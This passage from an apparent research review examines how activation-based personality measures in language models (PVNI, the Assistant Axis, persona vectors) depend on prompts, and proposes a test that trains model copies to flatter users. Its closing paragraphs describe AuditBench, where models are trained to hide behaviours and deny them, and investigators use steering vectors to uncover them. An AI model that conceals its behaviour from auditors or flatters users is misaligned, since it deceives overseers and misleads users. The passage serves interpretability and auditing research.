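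PVNI sometimes disagrees with direct scoring. For neuroticism in Llama-3-8B, PVNI gave 32 and the judge's score for open-ended answers was 12. For extraversion in Mistral-7B, the figures were 60 and 37. Ma and colleagues report correlations of at least 0.95 between the two methods for Qwen and Llama, but each correlation covers only five traits and ignores differences in overall level. They could test the method more directly by having the judge score the answers to the neutral prompt, which their procedure does not do. They also did not vary the neutral prompt in their rewording tests, although it determines $m^0$.

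They measured how far rewording changes the vectors themselves, so the earlier statement that nobody appears to have published such cosines was wrong. Across variants they describe as semantically equivalent, the mean cosine was 0.79 for extraversion, 0.87 for neuroticism and 0.92 for agreeableness. Vectors for neighbouring traits, such as extraversion and assertiveness, had cosines of 0.45 to 0.58. Close paraphrase therefore seems to matter much less than a change of format, at least for these three traits.

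An earlier version of Ma and colleagues' paper criticised questionnaires for confusing performed personas with "intrinsic dispositions". The published version describes personality as a stable bias in behaviour under a particular task, protocol and scoring rule, which better describes what PVNI measures.

Lu and colleagues compute their Assistant Axis by subtracting the average activation of role-played characters from that of the default Assistant, so the default is part of the axis's definition. They developed the list of 275 roles with Claude Sonnet 4, and it includes ghosts, bards and prophets as well as consultants. If the list had only human professions, the average character would be different, and so would the axis.

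Some of the evidence for the axis does not assume where the default lies. Lu and colleagues first ran principal component analysis on the role vectors alone. The first principal component ran from fantastical characters to roles such as evaluator and consultant. When they added the default Assistant, it fell only 3% of the way in from the consultant end, but near the middle on the other main components. So the default is unusual among these roles, and the subtraction did not cause this result. The first component still depends on having fantastical roles in the list.

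The default's position also moves during a conversation. The content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the Assistant Axis. Requests for code kept the model near its usual position, while emotional disclosures and questions about its inner life moved it away. A single $m^0$ is an average over the questions the researchers asked, so a different mix of questions would give a different default.

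Both scales therefore have a zero point that depends on the prompts. Comparisons are safer than absolute positions. If a researcher keeps the direction, questions and neutral prompt the same and measures a model before and after further training, the anchor cancels out of the difference:

$$(m^0_{\text{after}} - a)\cdot v - (m^0_{\text{before}} - a)\cdot v = (m^0_{\text{after}} - m^0_{\text{before}})\cdot v$$

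Here $a$ is any anchor point and $v$ is the direction. The result still depends on the prompts that produced $v$.

### Planting a trait

The decisive test would use models whose dispositions the experimenters already know because they trained them in. For sycophancy, it could go as follows.

1. One team trains several copies of a model to flatter users at different rates in ordinary conversations, for instance 10%, 30% and 60%, using examples of flattery without describing the trait.
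2. The same team trains two kinds of control. One learns to write about flatterers without flattering anyone itself, and the other learns to flatter only when told to.
3. A second team, which doesn't know how the first planted the trait or which copy is which, extracts sycophancy directions from the original model with at least three prompt families.
4. The second team records each copy's activations on ordinary requests, with no instruction about flattery, and uses the projections to predict how much it will flatter.
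5. A third group measures flattery in fresh conversations, including choices where flattery has a cost, and compares the results with the predictions.

The controls separate the three senses of having a trait. If the direction also gives a high score to the copy that only writes about flatterers, it is detecting knowledge of flattery. A high score for the copy that flatters only on request means the direction is detecting the ability to flatter. A direction that measures default behaviour should give high scores only to the copies that flatter without being asked.

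Using several prompt families shows how much of the prediction comes from wording. The predicted score for copy $m$ with prompt family $f$ can be written as

$$p_{mf} = \mu + a_m + b_f + c_{mf}$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average, $a_m$ is the part due to the copy, $b_f$ is the part due to the prompt family, and $c_{mf}$ is what remains for that combination. A large $b_f$ only moves the zero point, because it raises or lowers every copy's score equally. A large $c_{mf}$ is more serious, since the prompt family then affects which copy looks most sycophantic. Repeating each extraction with new questions would show how much of $c_{mf}$ is noise.

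The predictions should also be more accurate than those made from a small sample of the model's uninstructed answers. In the 53-trait audit, a few dozen such answers were enough to predict most labels. A direction would improve on the sample if it predicted flattery in situations the sample does not cover, or flattery that the model conceals during testing.

No study described here runs this test in full, but several come close. *Personality Vector* (Sun, Baek and Kim, 2025) compared a model prompted to have a personality with one trained to have it, and found cosines above 0.90 between their activations at every layer. They interpret this as strong alignment between the prompted and trained trait, but two related models reading the same text will have similar activations anyway. If both activations share a component of length 10, and each also has a trait component of length 3 that is perpendicular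 to the shared component and to the other trait component, their cosine is 100/109, or about 0.92, even though the cosine between the trait components is zero. It would be more informative to subtract the original model's activation from both before comparing them.

Gilg and colleagues tested their preference probes on versions of Llama-3.1-8B trained to have different characters. They found the same kind of transfer as between prompted personas, so the transfer does not depend on a persona prompt in context. Vo and colleagues' owl experiment, which also involved a planted preference, shows why the full test would need decoys too.

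The closest published setting is the *AuditBench* benchmark (Sheshadri et al., 2026). The researchers trained models to have hidden behaviours that they don't admit to when asked, then gave an AI investigator tools for finding those behaviours. One tool samples answers from the model while steering it with a vector. They tried honesty vectors, vectors that make the model continue as if it had already begun a revealing answer, and persona vectors. The persona vectors did worse than the other two. However, the task was to make a model reveal its behaviour, and a direction that fails at this could still predict the behaviour from activations.

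A later result on the same benchmark suggests that the extraction prompts may matter a lot. On two groups of Llama-3.3-70B models, the investigator found 42% to 44% of the hidden behaviours without steering and only 35% to 39% with the original honesty vector. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports 83% to 91% with a new honesty vector. The paper credits both new contrastive examples and a new way of applying the vector. Extracting a vector from the new examples and applying it in the old way would show how much of the improvement came from the examples.
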